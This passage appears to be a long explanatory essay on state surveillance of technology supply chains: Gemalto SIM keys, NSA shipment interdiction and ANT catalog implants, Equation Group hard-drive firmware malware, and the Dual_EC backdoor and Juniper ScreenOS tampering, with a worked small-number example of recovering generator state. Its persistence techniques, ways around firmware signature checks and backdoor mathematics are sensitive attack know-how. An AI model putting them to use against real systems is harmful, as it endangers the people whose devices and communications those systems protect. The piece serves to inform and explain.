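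Security experts objected mainly to the speed of the inquiry. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015), Ronald Prins of Fox-IT said that a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment was impossible in that time. Christopher Soghoian, a technologist at the ACLU, thought Gemalto had simply asked its security team which attacks it had noticed. Gemalto's description of the inquiry supports him, since the company said it relied in particular on the leaked documents and on past records from its monitoring tools. Those records could not reveal an intruder the tools had missed, and GCHQ's malware at Belgacom had gone unrecognized for about two years.

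Gemalto also claimed that stolen keys would expose only 2G phones, because a thief with 3G or 4G keys could not connect to the network. But a thief could still eavesdrop without connecting. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the claim flatly incorrect: "No encryption mechanism stands up to key theft." Some operators used their own secret algorithms, which a thief would also have needed, but Green did not believe these would stop GCHQ and the NSA.

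GCHQ very probably had malware on some of Gemalto's office computers, and it certainly collected keys in bulk from the industry's email. No published document shows that it took keys from the separate networks where Gemalto produced them. Gemalto's denial that this happened may be true, but its six-day investigation was too short to establish that. Its chief executive said the company would not sue, because its conclusions would be hard to prove in court.

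### Theft for intelligence and theft for companies

American officials have long said the United States does not steal secrets to benefit its companies. When the Huawei story broke, government spokeswoman Caitlin Hayden said the United States did not give intelligence to US companies "to enhance their international competitiveness or increase their bottom line".

The rule behind such statements restricts why the agencies take information, not what they take or from whom. President Obama put it in writing in January 2014, in Presidential Policy Directive 28, which allows the agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets to protect national security but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Jack Goldsmith (2015) notes in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage* that the United States does engage in economic espionage.

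The rule therefore allows an agency to copy Huawei's source code to find flaws for spying, but not to give the code to Cisco, Huawei's American competitor, to help it build better routers. Huawei could not have told from its servers which use was intended. By the same reasoning, an agency could copy a foreign AI laboratory's model weights to assess a military rival, as long as it did not pass them to a domestic competitor.

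No published document shows the NSA giving Huawei's secrets to an American company, so the public evidence in this case doesn't contradict the official claim. But the agency's interests and those of American firms were hard to separate. According to one of the Shotgiant slides, Huawei's "market expansion" affected the NSA's access to communications, so the company's growth might have made the agency's work harder. Other documents include concerns that Chinese companies were making Western ones "less relevant". Evidence against Huawei could also have helped its American competitors even if the NSA gave them nothing.

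The distinction does protect a company from foreign rivals selling copies of its products, but it does not protect the company's customers. It also did not help Gemalto, which nobody suspected of wrongdoing and which had its official headquarters in an allied country. The United States was Gemalto's largest market, and in 2012 the company won a $175 million contract to make the covers of American electronic passports.

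Critics thought the rule mostly suited the United States, which had written it. Goldsmith, quoted by Schneier, called the American position on intellectual property "self-serving hairsplitting". He later wrote that he had never seen an explanation of the principle that would convince anyone outside the United States. China nevertheless accepted a version of it in a September 2015 agreement with the United States against economic espionage by hacking. Rascoff, a legal scholar, thought it was unclear whether China would comply. CSIS, a Washington think tank that counts publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage, found that cases fell sharply after the agreement and returned to the old level within about a year. The count depends on what victims and governments choose to make public, so the real change may have been smaller or larger.

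## Altered hardware: intercepted shipments and reprogrammed firmware

A break-in at Huawei or Gemalto could help an agency spy on all of the supplier's customers. The NSA also altered individual devices. It diverted equipment in the post and installed implants before delivery, a practice called interdiction. In other cases, it rewrote the firmware of devices already in use, often over the internet.

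### From the order to the delivery

In June 2010 the chief of an NSA unit named Access and Target Development explained interdiction in an internal newsletter. Some of the agency's work, the chief wrote, is "very hands-on (literally!)". The article, the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. A target orders a server, a router or another network device, and the NSA finds out.
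2. With help from other American intelligence agencies, the NSA intercepts the shipment and diverts it to a secret location.
3. TAO employees open the package carefully and install a beacon, an implant that will later contact the NSA.
4. They repack the device and send it on to its original destination.
5. The customer installs the device. When the beacon calls a covert NSA server, operators use the connection to take further control of the device and survey the network.

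The chief called these operations "some of the most productive" in TAO because they place access points inside well-defended networks in advance. The customer then carries the implant past the firewall and plugs it in. Unlike a QUANTUM attack, which requires somebody to open a web page, interdiction works even on a router that nobody uses for browsing.

The chief's example was the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state phone company. The NSA knew the company had ordered devices for its internet backbone. Several months after the interdiction, a beacon called back, and the operators discovered that the country's mobile network, which the NSA had never got into before, used the same backbone. TAO could now automatically copy records showing whom subscribers called and where they were, and it went on to obtain records from other networks in the region and the content of some calls.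 The NSA had expected only internet traffic, so the best part of the result was luck. This is the unit's own account, but it is specific about the target and the data.

The Intercept describes another case from a 2013 NSA program review. At an "overseas location", the agency intercepted equipment that a target had ordered from a Chinese manufacturer for a network carrying classified phone calls. According to a slide in the review, the NSA could do this because it knew in detail how the target bought its hardware. An agency therefore has to spy on a target's purchasing before it can intercept its shipments, and one way is to search suppliers' email, as GCHQ did.

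It is still unclear who took the parcels. *Core Secrets*, an article on the NSA's undercover work, points out that *Stealthy Techniques* doesn't identify them. Other documents in the article suggest that clandestine field agents may have done some of the intercepting and implanting. According to The Intercept, one program that used human agents for such work had a presence in Beijing, South Korea and Germany, which all have telecommunications manufacturers. A presentation on the joint NSA and CIA teams in American diplomatic buildings also mentions supply-chain "opportunities" at their roughly 80 sites.

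An agency could instead alter a product at the factory. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had done this to server motherboards sold by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and two of the story's named sources doubted its conclusions. Eva Galperin of EFF told The Intercept that such an attack was plausible but highly risky for the attacker. Intercepting a shipment is safer because only the chosen customer receives an altered device, so fewer people could find the implant. According to a cooperative source cited in an American intelligence wiki, France had no need to intercept equipment in Senegal because its foreign intelligence service supplied computers and fax machines to the country's security services from 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything they processed.

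### Cisco's protest and the decoy addresses

Two photographs accompany the 2010 article, one of NSA staff opening a package and the other of a "load station" implanting a beacon. The text names no manufacturer, but when Glenn Greenwald published the document in his book *No Place to Hide* in May 2014, Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identified the equipment in the picture as a Cisco router. Cisco complained to President Obama that month, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Complains To Obama About NSA Adding Spyware To Routers*. By March 2015, Cisco was offering to ship equipment to fake addresses, according to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "implants"*.

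A decoy address helps if the agency picks out parcels by the name and address on the label, but much less if it is reading the email in which Cisco and the customer agree on the decoy. It also gives the customer no way to tell whether anyone opened the device in transit. American intelligence agencies had the same difficulty with their own country's supply chains. In a secret 2009 report quoted by The Intercept, they wrote that they lacked the access and technology for "reliable detection" of such operations.

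### The ANT catalog

The NSA had many products to install once it reached a device. Many are in the ANT catalog, the product pages of the NSA group that developed the implants, which *Der Spiegel* described in Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker's *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (2013). Most of the pages carry dates between June and October 2008, and at least one is from April 2009. These are some of the entries in the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008):

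| Product | Where it went | What it did | Status | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JETPLOW | Cisco firewalls | Restored another implant at each start | Widely deployed | $0 |
| FEEDTROUGH | Juniper firewalls | Restored either or both of two implants at each start | Deployed on many targets | Not listed |
| HEADWATER | Huawei routers | Examined all traffic passing through | Ready for use | Not listed |
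| IRONCHEF | HP servers | Reinstalled a deleted implant with the help of a hidden radio device | Ready for use | $0 |
| IRATEMONK | Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung hard drives | Installed an implant when the computer started | Deployed | $0 |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | A USB plug | Gave a disconnected computer a radio link | Due January 2009 | $1,015,000 for 50 |
| FIREWALK | A network socket | Copied and injected traffic by radio | Prototype due August 2008 | $537,000 for 50 |
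| RAGEMASTER | A monitor cable | Let a radar unit read the screen | In use | $30 |

The zero prices presumably mean that another copy of finished software cost nothing, and they exclude development costs. The USB plugs cost $20,300 each because they contained a miniature computer and a radio. COTTONMOUTH-I, FIREWALK and the iPhone implant DROPOUTJEEP were unfinished when ANT wrote their pages, so their entries alone are not evidence of use. WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* notes that the first version of DROPOUTJEEP would have needed someone to handle the phone.

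JETPLOW and FEEDTROUGH were supporting tools for BANANAGLEE, a spying implant that an ordinary restart or software update could remove. JETPLOW sat in the Cisco firewall's firmware and restored BANANAGLEE by altering the operating system each time it loaded. If BANANAGLEE did not support the operating system version, JETPLOW could leave a simpler backdoor for the NSA to return through later. FEEDTROUGH worked only with operating system versions on its list. With any other version, the Juniper firewall started normally, without the implants. A routine update from Juniper could therefore shut the NSA out until the agency extended the list.

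Shipping equipment to a decoy address would not have protected customers from many of these products. The NSA could send HEADWATER to a Huawei router over the internet, and could install JETPLOW remotely if BANANAGLEE was already on the firewall. IRONCHEF, however, required interdiction because somebody had to put extra hardware in the server. A "non-technical operator" with a USB stick could install a similar product on Dell servers. HEADWATER was also part of TURBOPANDA, a joint NSA and CIA project against Huawei equipment.

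The makers denied knowing about the implants. The Daily Dot relayed *Der Spiegel*'s view that Cisco, Huawei and Juniper did not appear to have cooperated. Nothing in the catalog entries contradicts the denials. The NSA could buy and study the equipment without the makers' help.

### Why an infected drive survives a clean-up

A hard drive's controller chip runs its own program, called firmware, which carries out every request to read or write data and corrects errors. Formatting the drive or reinstalling Windows sends the controller a series of these requests, which replace data on the disk but don't change the firmware.

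IRATEMONK exploited the way a computer starts. Before loading an operating system, the computer reads the master boot record, a short program at the beginning of the disk, from the drive. The drive's altered firmware supplied a different program, which installed the NSA's implant. If the owner wiped the disk, the firmware could reinstall the implant the next time the computer started.

The owner also can't check for this by reading the disk, because its contents are read through the controller. In a comment on Schneier's *IRATEMONK* (2014), Nicholas Weaver explained that the firmware could supply the bad boot record only when the machine was starting and a clean one afterwards. An investigator who started the computer from a CD and then examined the disk would find nothing wrong. But the drive cannot distinguish a normal start from being connected to another machine, so Weaver thought an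 investigator could expose the implant by connecting it to one.

Checking the firmware itself was even harder. Costin Raiu, a researcher at the Russian security firm Kaspersky, noted in 2015 that drives had a standard command for writing firmware but none for reading it. A read command would not have been enough, because altered firmware could return a copy of the original. Installing the maker's latest firmware did not always help. Some areas stayed unchanged, and in one case the update failed because the drive reported that it already had the latest version. Kaspersky concluded that it was easier and cheaper to throw away a suspect drive and buy a new one.

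### Kaspersky finds the Equation Group

Kaspersky had found real software for infecting drives in this way. Its *Equation Group* (2015) described a group of hackers active since at least 2001, which Kaspersky named for its fondness for encryption. The researchers first came across the group on a computer in the Middle East that they called "The Magnet of Threats" because so many groups had infected it. While studying Regin there, they noticed a module that belonged to none of the known groups. By searching for similar code and shared control servers, they found the rest of the group's tools.

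Kaspersky counted the victims using reports from its antivirus users and a technique called sinkholing, in which it took over about two dozen of the more than 300 domains that the group's malware used and recorded which infected computers tried to contact them. It found more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, including Iran, Russia, Syria, Belgium and the United States. The victims included governments, telecommunications companies, nuclear researchers and companies developing encryption.

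Because the malware could delete itself, Kaspersky thought the true total over the years was probably in the tens of thousands. It also found what looked like serial numbers in the code, which would imply about 2,000 infections a month in 2008 if each number stood for one infection, but that is a big assumption. The count of 500 is much firmer, although the countries on the list partly reflect where people use Kaspersky's software.

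As TAO did with VALIDATOR, the group usually checked its targets with a small implant before installing a larger one. Two of the larger platforms had a module for reprogramming hard drives:

- The older version, apparently compiled in 2010, covered six categories of drive from Maxtor, Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung.
- The newer one, apparently compiled in 2013, covered 12 categories and added makers such as Hitachi, Toshiba and Micron, including some drives that use flash memory instead of a spinning disk.

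Each module could install new firmware and store data in a hidden part of the drive, where it would survive formatting. Kaspersky found only a few victims targeted with the module. It found the installer but not the altered firmware, which the attackers supplied separately. *Drive Firmware Security*, a later analysis of the 2010 version by trulycrisp, notes that the firmware implants themselves remained undocumented. It is therefore fairly clear how the group got into a drive, but much less clear what its firmware did there.

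Kaspersky's researchers thought an attacker would need the drive makers' internal documents. EFF disagreed and pointed to two projects from 2013 in which outsiders had altered drive firmware without a manufacturer's help. One project used only public information and reverse engineering. The module is therefore not evidence that the drive makers cooperated.

### The conference CD and the USB worm

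The Equation Group also sent malware by post. In 2009, some scientists returned home from a conference in Houston and later received a CD of the proceedings and pictures. When they put it in a computer, it showed a slideshow and ran a hidden installer. The installer used previously unknown flaws to gain control of the computer and tried to install the group's first-stage implant.

Kaspersky did not believe that the organizers had done this on purpose. It suggested that someone had intercepted the discs and replaced them, but did not know how. The attackers could also have altered the discs at the company that copied them, rather than intercepting them in the mail. Either way, the scientists had good reason to trust a disc from an event they had attended.

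Another tool, which Kaspersky named Fanny, reached networks with no internet connection. Fanny was a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, and it spread on USB sticks. On a disconnected computer, it collected basic information about the system and saved it in a hidden area of the stick. When somebody plugged the stick into an infected computer that was online, Fanny sent the information to the attackers. The attackers could send commands back the same way.

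The USB stick method required no radio equipment and nobody on site working for the agency, but each exchange had to wait for someone to carry the stick between the two computers. COTTONMOUTH-I could maintain a radio link instead, if somebody had planted the plug and had a receiver within range. Disconnecting a network therefore made an operation slower or more expensive, but the network could still be reached as long as people brought in USB sticks and new equipment.

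### Was it the NSA?

Kaspersky did not name a country. Much of the evidence for the NSA comes from comparing Kaspersky's findings with the leaked documents:

- The catalog's entry for IRATEMONK lists the same four drive makers as the older Equation module. Newer brands appear only in the later version, as one would expect if the NSA had continued to develop the product. F-Secure, a Finnish security firm, also concluded that Kaspersky had found parts of IRATEMONK.
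- The malware contains a keylogger named GROK, which is also the name of a keylogger in NSA documents that *Der Spiegel* published. Two other names in the code, STRAITACID and STRAITSHOOTER, resemble STRAITBIZARRE, an NSA implant in the catalog.
- Four time stamps that the developers left in the code, from July to October 2008, fall between 10 a.m. and 5:30 p.m. in a time zone that matches summer time on the American east coast.
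- Fanny used two unknown flaws before Stuxnet did. Kaspersky concluded that the two groups were the same or worked closely together.
- An anonymous former NSA employee told Reuters that the agency had developed the malware.

The drive makers and the name GROK are the best of these clues. The time stamps are weaker evidence because anyone can forge them and millions of people work in that time zone. A forger could also have copied names from the leaks, but Kaspersky's software had blocked Fanny in December 2008, five years before the catalog became public. The Shadow Brokers' later release of tools strengthened the case. Schneier's verdict in 2015, "almost certainly the NSA", seems right, although the evidence does not rule out that the CIA or another partner worked on some of the tools.

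EFF wrote that some people found it significant that only Kaspersky, a Russian company, had reported on the group. It noted that antivirus firms in the Five Eyes countries may face pressure to conceal their governments' malware. Kaspersky may have had the opposite incentive, but it published enough technical detail for other firms to check its work.

### Rare, or rarely found?

Kaspersky thought the group saved the drive module for its most valuable victims or very unusual circumstances. This is plausible, since Kaspersky estimated that developing the module took months and millions of dollars. Drive models differ, manufacturers keep changing their firmware, and a mistake could ruin the drive and alert its owner. Weaver also thought the implant would point straight to the NSA if anyone found it. He suggested the agency would often do better with ordinary-looking malware, or with code that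 existed only in memory and disappeared when the computer restarted.

The other explanation is that nobody could detect the infected drives. Kaspersky's antivirus program could find the installer on the main computer but could not inspect the firmware, so if the attackers deleted the installer after using it, the computer would look clean. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher who had found flaws in Apple's startup firmware, told The Intercept in 2019 that it was "very puzzling" how little evidence of firmware attacks had emerged. He said that either the industry was bad at detecting them or attackers used them only in highly selective operations.

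Both explanations are probably partly true. Kaspersky recovered 35 different plugins for one of the group's platforms, so it had good evidence of what the attackers normally left on a computer. If they had routinely reprogrammed drives, they would probably have left the module behind more often. Still, the few known victims are only a minimum. By contrast, the firewall implants JETPLOW and FEEDTROUGH were already on many targets in 2008. Owners rarely run antivirus programs on a firewall, and one implant gives access to traffic from the whole network behind it.

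Researchers have since found a few other firmware attacks in real use. trulycrisp mentions LoJax, which infected the firmware that starts a computer, and iLOBleed, which infected the separate controller that administrators use to manage a server remotely. A 2012 page in the American intelligence agencies' internal wiki also appears to refer to Chinese and Russian implants in the BIOS, the startup firmware of that period.

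### Signed firmware and roots of trust

Most of the firmware implants in the catalog depended on devices running any firmware installed on them. Signed firmware is meant to prevent this. The maker signs each version with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key before accepting it, so an intruder without the secret key can't produce a version that passes. In 2015, Raiu suggested signed firmware for hard drives, along with a physical switch to block changes and a reliable way to read the firmware.

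An attacker who can rewrite the code that checks firmware can skip the check. A hardware root of trust solves this by putting the first check in code or circuits that nobody can change after manufacture. When the device starts, this fixed part verifies the first piece of firmware, which then verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system. According to The Intercept, Weaver argued in a post on the website Lawfare that Apple's iPhone and Intel's Boot Guard, a processor feature, already worked this way. In his view, this could keep a computer with a trustworthy processor safe even if its motherboard carried a malicious chip.

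A device that checks its firmware properly should block an unsigned implant like JETPLOW or IRATEMONK, whether it arrives over the internet or a technician installs it after opening the parcel. American Megatrends and Phoenix Technologies, two makers of startup firmware, told The Intercept that newer systems had much better protection than those in the documents. They were defending their own products, but the general claim is credible because older BIOS firmware often had no such check.

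Several ways in remain:

- **Flaws in signed code.** A signature proves who made a program but not that it is safe. GrayFish, the Equation Group's most advanced platform, got around Windows' signature check by exploiting a flaw in a genuine, signed driver that came with a CD-copying program. Researchers had discovered the flaw in 2009, but the signature was still valid in 2015.
- **Stolen signing keys.** With the maker's secret key, an agency could sign its own implant. This makes the maker itself a more attractive target.
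- **Added hardware.** COTTONMOUTH-I and FIREWALK were extra devices hidden in plugs and sockets. A check of the computer's own firmware would not notice them.
- **Unprotected parts.** Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that a server has dozens of components with their own firmware. Attackers can look for one that does not check signatures, or for old equipment that never receives updates.

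FitzPatrick thought that only destructive testing could prove a server was clean. The tester would have to take the server apart and compare it with one known to be good, and FitzPatrick thought it "difficult to impossible" to define what a good one was.

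## Weakened encryption: Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

Signature checks block firmware that the maker never approved, but they don't help if the maker's own release contains a weakness. Between 2012 and 2015, Juniper's official firewall software contained a number that an intruder had put there, probably to decrypt customers' traffic. The number was part of Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA had designed and pushed into international standards. Dual_EC very probably gave the NSA a backdoor, and the intruder needed to change little more than that number to turn Juniper's copy into their own backdoor.

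### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption keys are random numbers. A computer gathers a little true randomness from its hardware and expands it with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that keeps a secret internal number called the state. Each time a program requests a random number, the generator updates the state and calculates an output from it. The formula is public, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output.

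Some of the generator's outputs are also public. When two computers set up an encrypted connection, each sends the other a nonce, a random number for one-time use, before encryption begins. The same generator often then produces the secret key. An eavesdropper who can work back from the nonce to the generator's state can calculate the key, however strong the cipher is. He needs only a copy of the traffic, which he can decrypt years after recording it.

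### How Dual_EC works

Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding together s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ, which is quick to compute even when s is enormous. No publicly known method can feasibly recover s from Q and sQ on a curve of the size Dual_EC uses, which has about 2²⁵⁶ points.

The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If s is the state and x( ) means "the x-coordinate of", the basic generator does two things at each step:

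1. It replaces the state s with s' = x(sP).
2. It calculates x(s'Q), drops the first 16 of its 256 bits, and outputs the other 240.

The weakness is that there is always a number e for which P = eQ. Nobody can work out e from the two points alone, but whoever creates the points can choose e first and calculate one point from the other.

Someone who knows e and sees one output is missing only 16 bits of x(s'Q), so he has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities to try. About half of them are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. One of the rest gives the point s'Q, and multiplying it by e gives

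e(s'Q) = s'(eQ) = s'P.

The x-coordinate of s'P is the generator's next state, so the attacker doesn't need to learn s' itself. About 32,000 candidate states remain, and the attacker can use the next output to eliminate the wrong ones. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tested this with their own Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output, two more than a single step produces, were enough to identify the state.

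### An example with small numbers

Take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17, and let Q be the point (5, 1). The multiples of Q repeat after 19 steps, so 20Q is the same point as Q. Their x-coordinates are:

| Multiple of Q | 1, 18 | 2, 17 | 3, 16 | 4, 15 | 5, 14 | 6, 13 | 7, 12 | 8, 11 | 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-coordinate | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

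Suppose the designer secretly chose e = 3, so that P = 3Q. To imitate the missing bits, this generator publishes only the last digit of each output. If it starts with the state 9, it produces:

| Step | New state | Full output | Published digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x(9P) = x(27Q) = x(8Q) = 13 | x(13Q) = 16 | 6 |
| 2 | x(13P) = x(39Q) = x(Q) = 5 | x(5Q) = 9 | 9 |
| 3 | x(5P) = x(15Q) = 3 | x(3Q) = 10 | 0 |

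The designer sees the digit 6, so the full output was 6 or 16. He takes a point with each x-coordinate and multiplies it by 3:

- If the output was 6, the point is 2Q. Three times 2Q is 6Q, so the next state would be 16. The generator would then output x(16Q) = 10 and publish 0.
- If the output was 16, the point is 6Q. Three times 6Q is 18Q, so the next state would be 5. The generator would then output x(5Q) = 9 and publish 9.

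The generator publishes 9, so the state is 5. The designer can then calculate the third digit, 0, and all the later ones. The point with x-coordinate 16 could also be 13Q, but the result would be the same, because three times 13Q is 39Q = Q, which has the same x-coordinate as 18Q.

On a curve this small, anyone can find e from the table. For the real curve, the table would be impossibly long, but multiplying a point by a known e would still be quick.

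### What the attack costs in practice

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life. "No one has done it yet," he said. Researchers had published such a demonstration the month before. They replaced the points in several widely used encryption libraries with points for which they knew e, then used a cluster of 16 processors to attack TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) summarizes the results.

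How long an attack took depended on how much raw output each library revealed. One version of RSA Security's BSAFE library sent enough consecutive bytes for an attacker to recover its state in at most 2.4 seconds. Another version revealed only 28 bytes at a time, so the attacker had to guess 32 bits instead of 16, which took up to 64 minutes. Attacking Microsoft's library took about three hours in the hardest case. OpenSSL's certified version of Dual_EC failed its self-test whenever someone switched it on, so probably nobody used it.

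In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal, Extended Random, that would have made TLS send longer nonces. The stated reason was that nonces should be at least twice as long as the security level, but Bernstein and colleagues found no known attack that this would prevent. The longer nonces would, however, have spared an attacker the 16 extra bits of guessing. The proposal never became a standard, though BSAFE included it as an option.

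### How the NSA's generator became a standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets encryption standards for the American government, and much of industry follows them. Its Dual_EC standard lists two NIST employees as authors. But in slides from December 2013, NIST said the generator's constants, P and Q, came "ultimately" from its designers at the NSA.

The effort to make Dual_EC an international standard had begun by 2003. That year the United States objected to an entire International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draft on random numbers and submitted a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. ISO published its version in 2005.

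In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the American standards committee, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Anyone with that private key could calculate e. Johnson said that generating Q another way would have made it much harder for the designers to know e, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea. He also said he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

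Others saw the problem before the standard came out. By January 2005, two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom had described the backdoor, and ways to avoid it, in a patent application. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the American committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added instructions for generating one's own points but advised against doing so. A product that used its own points could not get Dual_EC certified for government use.

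NIST published the standard in June 2006, with Dual_EC as one of four approved generators. A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor easier to exploit. Under the 2006 rules, a program could mix fresh input into the state between requests, which often defeated the attack. The revision added an update that restored the link between one output and the next state. Its official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues point out a simpler change that would have done this without helping an attacker.

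Dan Shumow and Ferguson made the flaw widely known at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They were careful not to accuse NIST of inserting a backdoor on purpose, and said they did not know whether the designer had the secret number e. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard because it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

### The 2013 reports and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013, The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian used Snowden's documents to report on the NSA's SIGINT Enabling Project, which aimed to influence commercial products and encryption standards so that the agency could exploit them. The Guardian put the project's budget for that year at about $250 million, more than ten times the yearly cost of PRISM. The money covered work on many kinds of product, not only Dual_EC. According to The New York Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that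 the agency had engineered the flaw in a 2006 NIST standard, and in one memo the agency called its effort to promote the standard "a challenge in finesse".

Cryptographers had expected Dual_EC to fall out of use after 2007 because it was slow and its output was slightly biased, but NIST's records listed it in dozens of commercial products. It was probably only an option in most of them, but it was the default in RSA's BSAFE. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Cryptography Engineering, 19 September 2013) noted that RSA was warning developers not to use it. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default. NIST advised against the generator in September 2013 and withdrew its support in 2014.

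George said the NSA wanted Dual_EC in the standard so that it could use the generator itself, and that nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the NSA paying a company to make it the default for other people.

It is mathematically certain that whoever created Q could have kept e, and NIST says the NSA supplied Q. The memos, the RSA deal and the refusal to allow a safer Q strongly suggest that the NSA did keep e, but they do not prove it. Nobody has published e, and no public document shows the NSA using it against a particular target.

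### Juniper's five changes

Juniper's NetScreen devices were firewalls that could also connect offices through VPNs. After the company announced in 2015 that someone had tampered with their operating system, ScreenOS, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, compared dozens of its versions. They found that the most important changes dated from version 6.2, which Juniper had released in October 2008:

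1. Juniper added Dual_EC, with its own Q instead of NIST's, to supply starting values for an older generator named X9.31.
2. ScreenOS now restarted X9.31 every time it needed random numbers, where previously it had done so once in 10,000 calls.
3. The restart routine set a shared loop counter to its final value. The loop that should have run X9.31 therefore stopped before it began, and ScreenOS handed out raw Dual_EC output.
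4. The nonces that ScreenOS sent when setting up a VPN grew from 20 bytes to 32.
5. ScreenOS began to prepare nonces in advance, usually before it generated the secret key for the same connection.

The attack depended on the first four changes. If X9.31 had run, it would have scrambled the output and hidden the state. An attacker also needs at least about 26 bytes of a single output, so the old 20-byte nonces would have been too short. A 32-byte nonce contained the full output of one step, plus two bytes for checking a guess at the state. The fifth change made the attack easier. Knowing e lets an attacker calculate later outputs but not earlier ones, so he needs a nonce generated before the key. After the change, he could usually decrypt a connection after recording only that connection.

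The researchers tested this on a NetScreen device they had bought. They installed a Q for which they knew e, set up VPN connections in three configurations and decrypted all three from the recorded traffic. In one older mode, however, the two sides also used a shared password to derive the keys, so a strong password would have kept the connection secure.

The five changes together look like a design for eavesdropping, but the firmware cannot show what Juniper's engineers intended. At least one change has an ordinary explanation. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that Dual_EC was about 125 times slower than X9.31, which is a good reason to prepare nonces in advance. The counter error could have been an honest mistake, and it was hard to see. Several experienced researchers who expected to find a bug in that routine missed it,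 as did the laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use. The longer nonces are harder to explain, since the researchers knew of no cryptographic advantage to exceeding 20 bytes.

### The intruders' changes

By August 2012 someone had altered Juniper's source code again, changing only the x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer for a self-test that would otherwise have failed. By April 2013 someone had also added a secret password that gave anyone who knew it full control of a NetScreen device. This second backdoor was conventional and did not involve Dual_EC.

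In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used Dual_EC safely because it used its own value for Q and passed the output through the X9.31 generator. Both statements were wrong, because the X9.31 generator never ran and the intruder had already replaced Q in the newest releases.

Juniper said on 17 December 2015 that it had found "unauthorized code" during an internal review. It gave few details, but outsiders could compare the patched firmware with the old. Two days later, ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) explained how a changed constant in Dual_EC could let someone passively decrypt VPN traffic. Juniper's first patch only restored its original Q, so anyone who knew the e for that Q could still read the connections. Juniper removed Dual_EC from ScreenOS later, after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

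### Who was responsible

The firmware proves what changed and roughly when, but not who changed it. It also does not prove that the intruder knew the e for the new Q, although there is hardly any other reason to replace the point and adjust the self-test to match.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) blamed both backdoors on APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It cited an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. According to the article, Juniper noticed in 2012 that hackers had stolen the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. The company took this for ordinary theft of trade secrets and did not realize that the hackers soon returned and altered the code on the server where it prepared new releases. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence.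 The article is detailed and plausible, but nobody has published the internal document. The article also dates the login backdoor to 2014, a year after the password appeared in the firmware.

Three Juniper employees and a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that the Department of Defense had made including Dual_EC a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper agreed despite knowing about the suspected backdoor. Juniper has confirmed only that it added Dual_EC "at the request of a customer", according to *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from Stephen Lynch's office.

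Juniper has never explained the origin of its own Q. If the company generated the point at random and kept no secret, the 2008 design gave nobody access. If the NSA supplied the point, the agency could have read the VPN traffic of Juniper's customers for four years. No public evidence settles which happened. British and American agencies wanted to get into these firewalls. The ANT catalog offered implants for them, and according to a 2011 document, GCHQ had exploits for at least 13 NetScreen models. The agencies may have wanted these tools because they had no Dual_EC backdoor, or because they wanted more than passive access.

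Sixteen members of Congress questioned Juniper in a June 2020 letter (Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*). In its reply, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and said that Dual_EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That may be true of how the hackers got into Juniper's network, but Dual_EC let them gain access to customers' traffic by changing a number.

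In early 2021 another group asked the NSA whether it had known of a backdoor when it submitted Dual_EC to NIST, and whether it had asked Juniper to use a different Q. The group also requested a "lessons learned" report on Dual_EC that NSA officials had mentioned to Wyden's staff in 2018. A Wyden aide told Bloomberg that the NSA now said it could not find the report.

### Changing the key to a backdoor

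The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Mathematically, Dual_EC fits this description well. A rival who knows P and Q but not e cannot use the backdoor, so it is far safer for its owner than an ordinary software flaw, which anyone might find.

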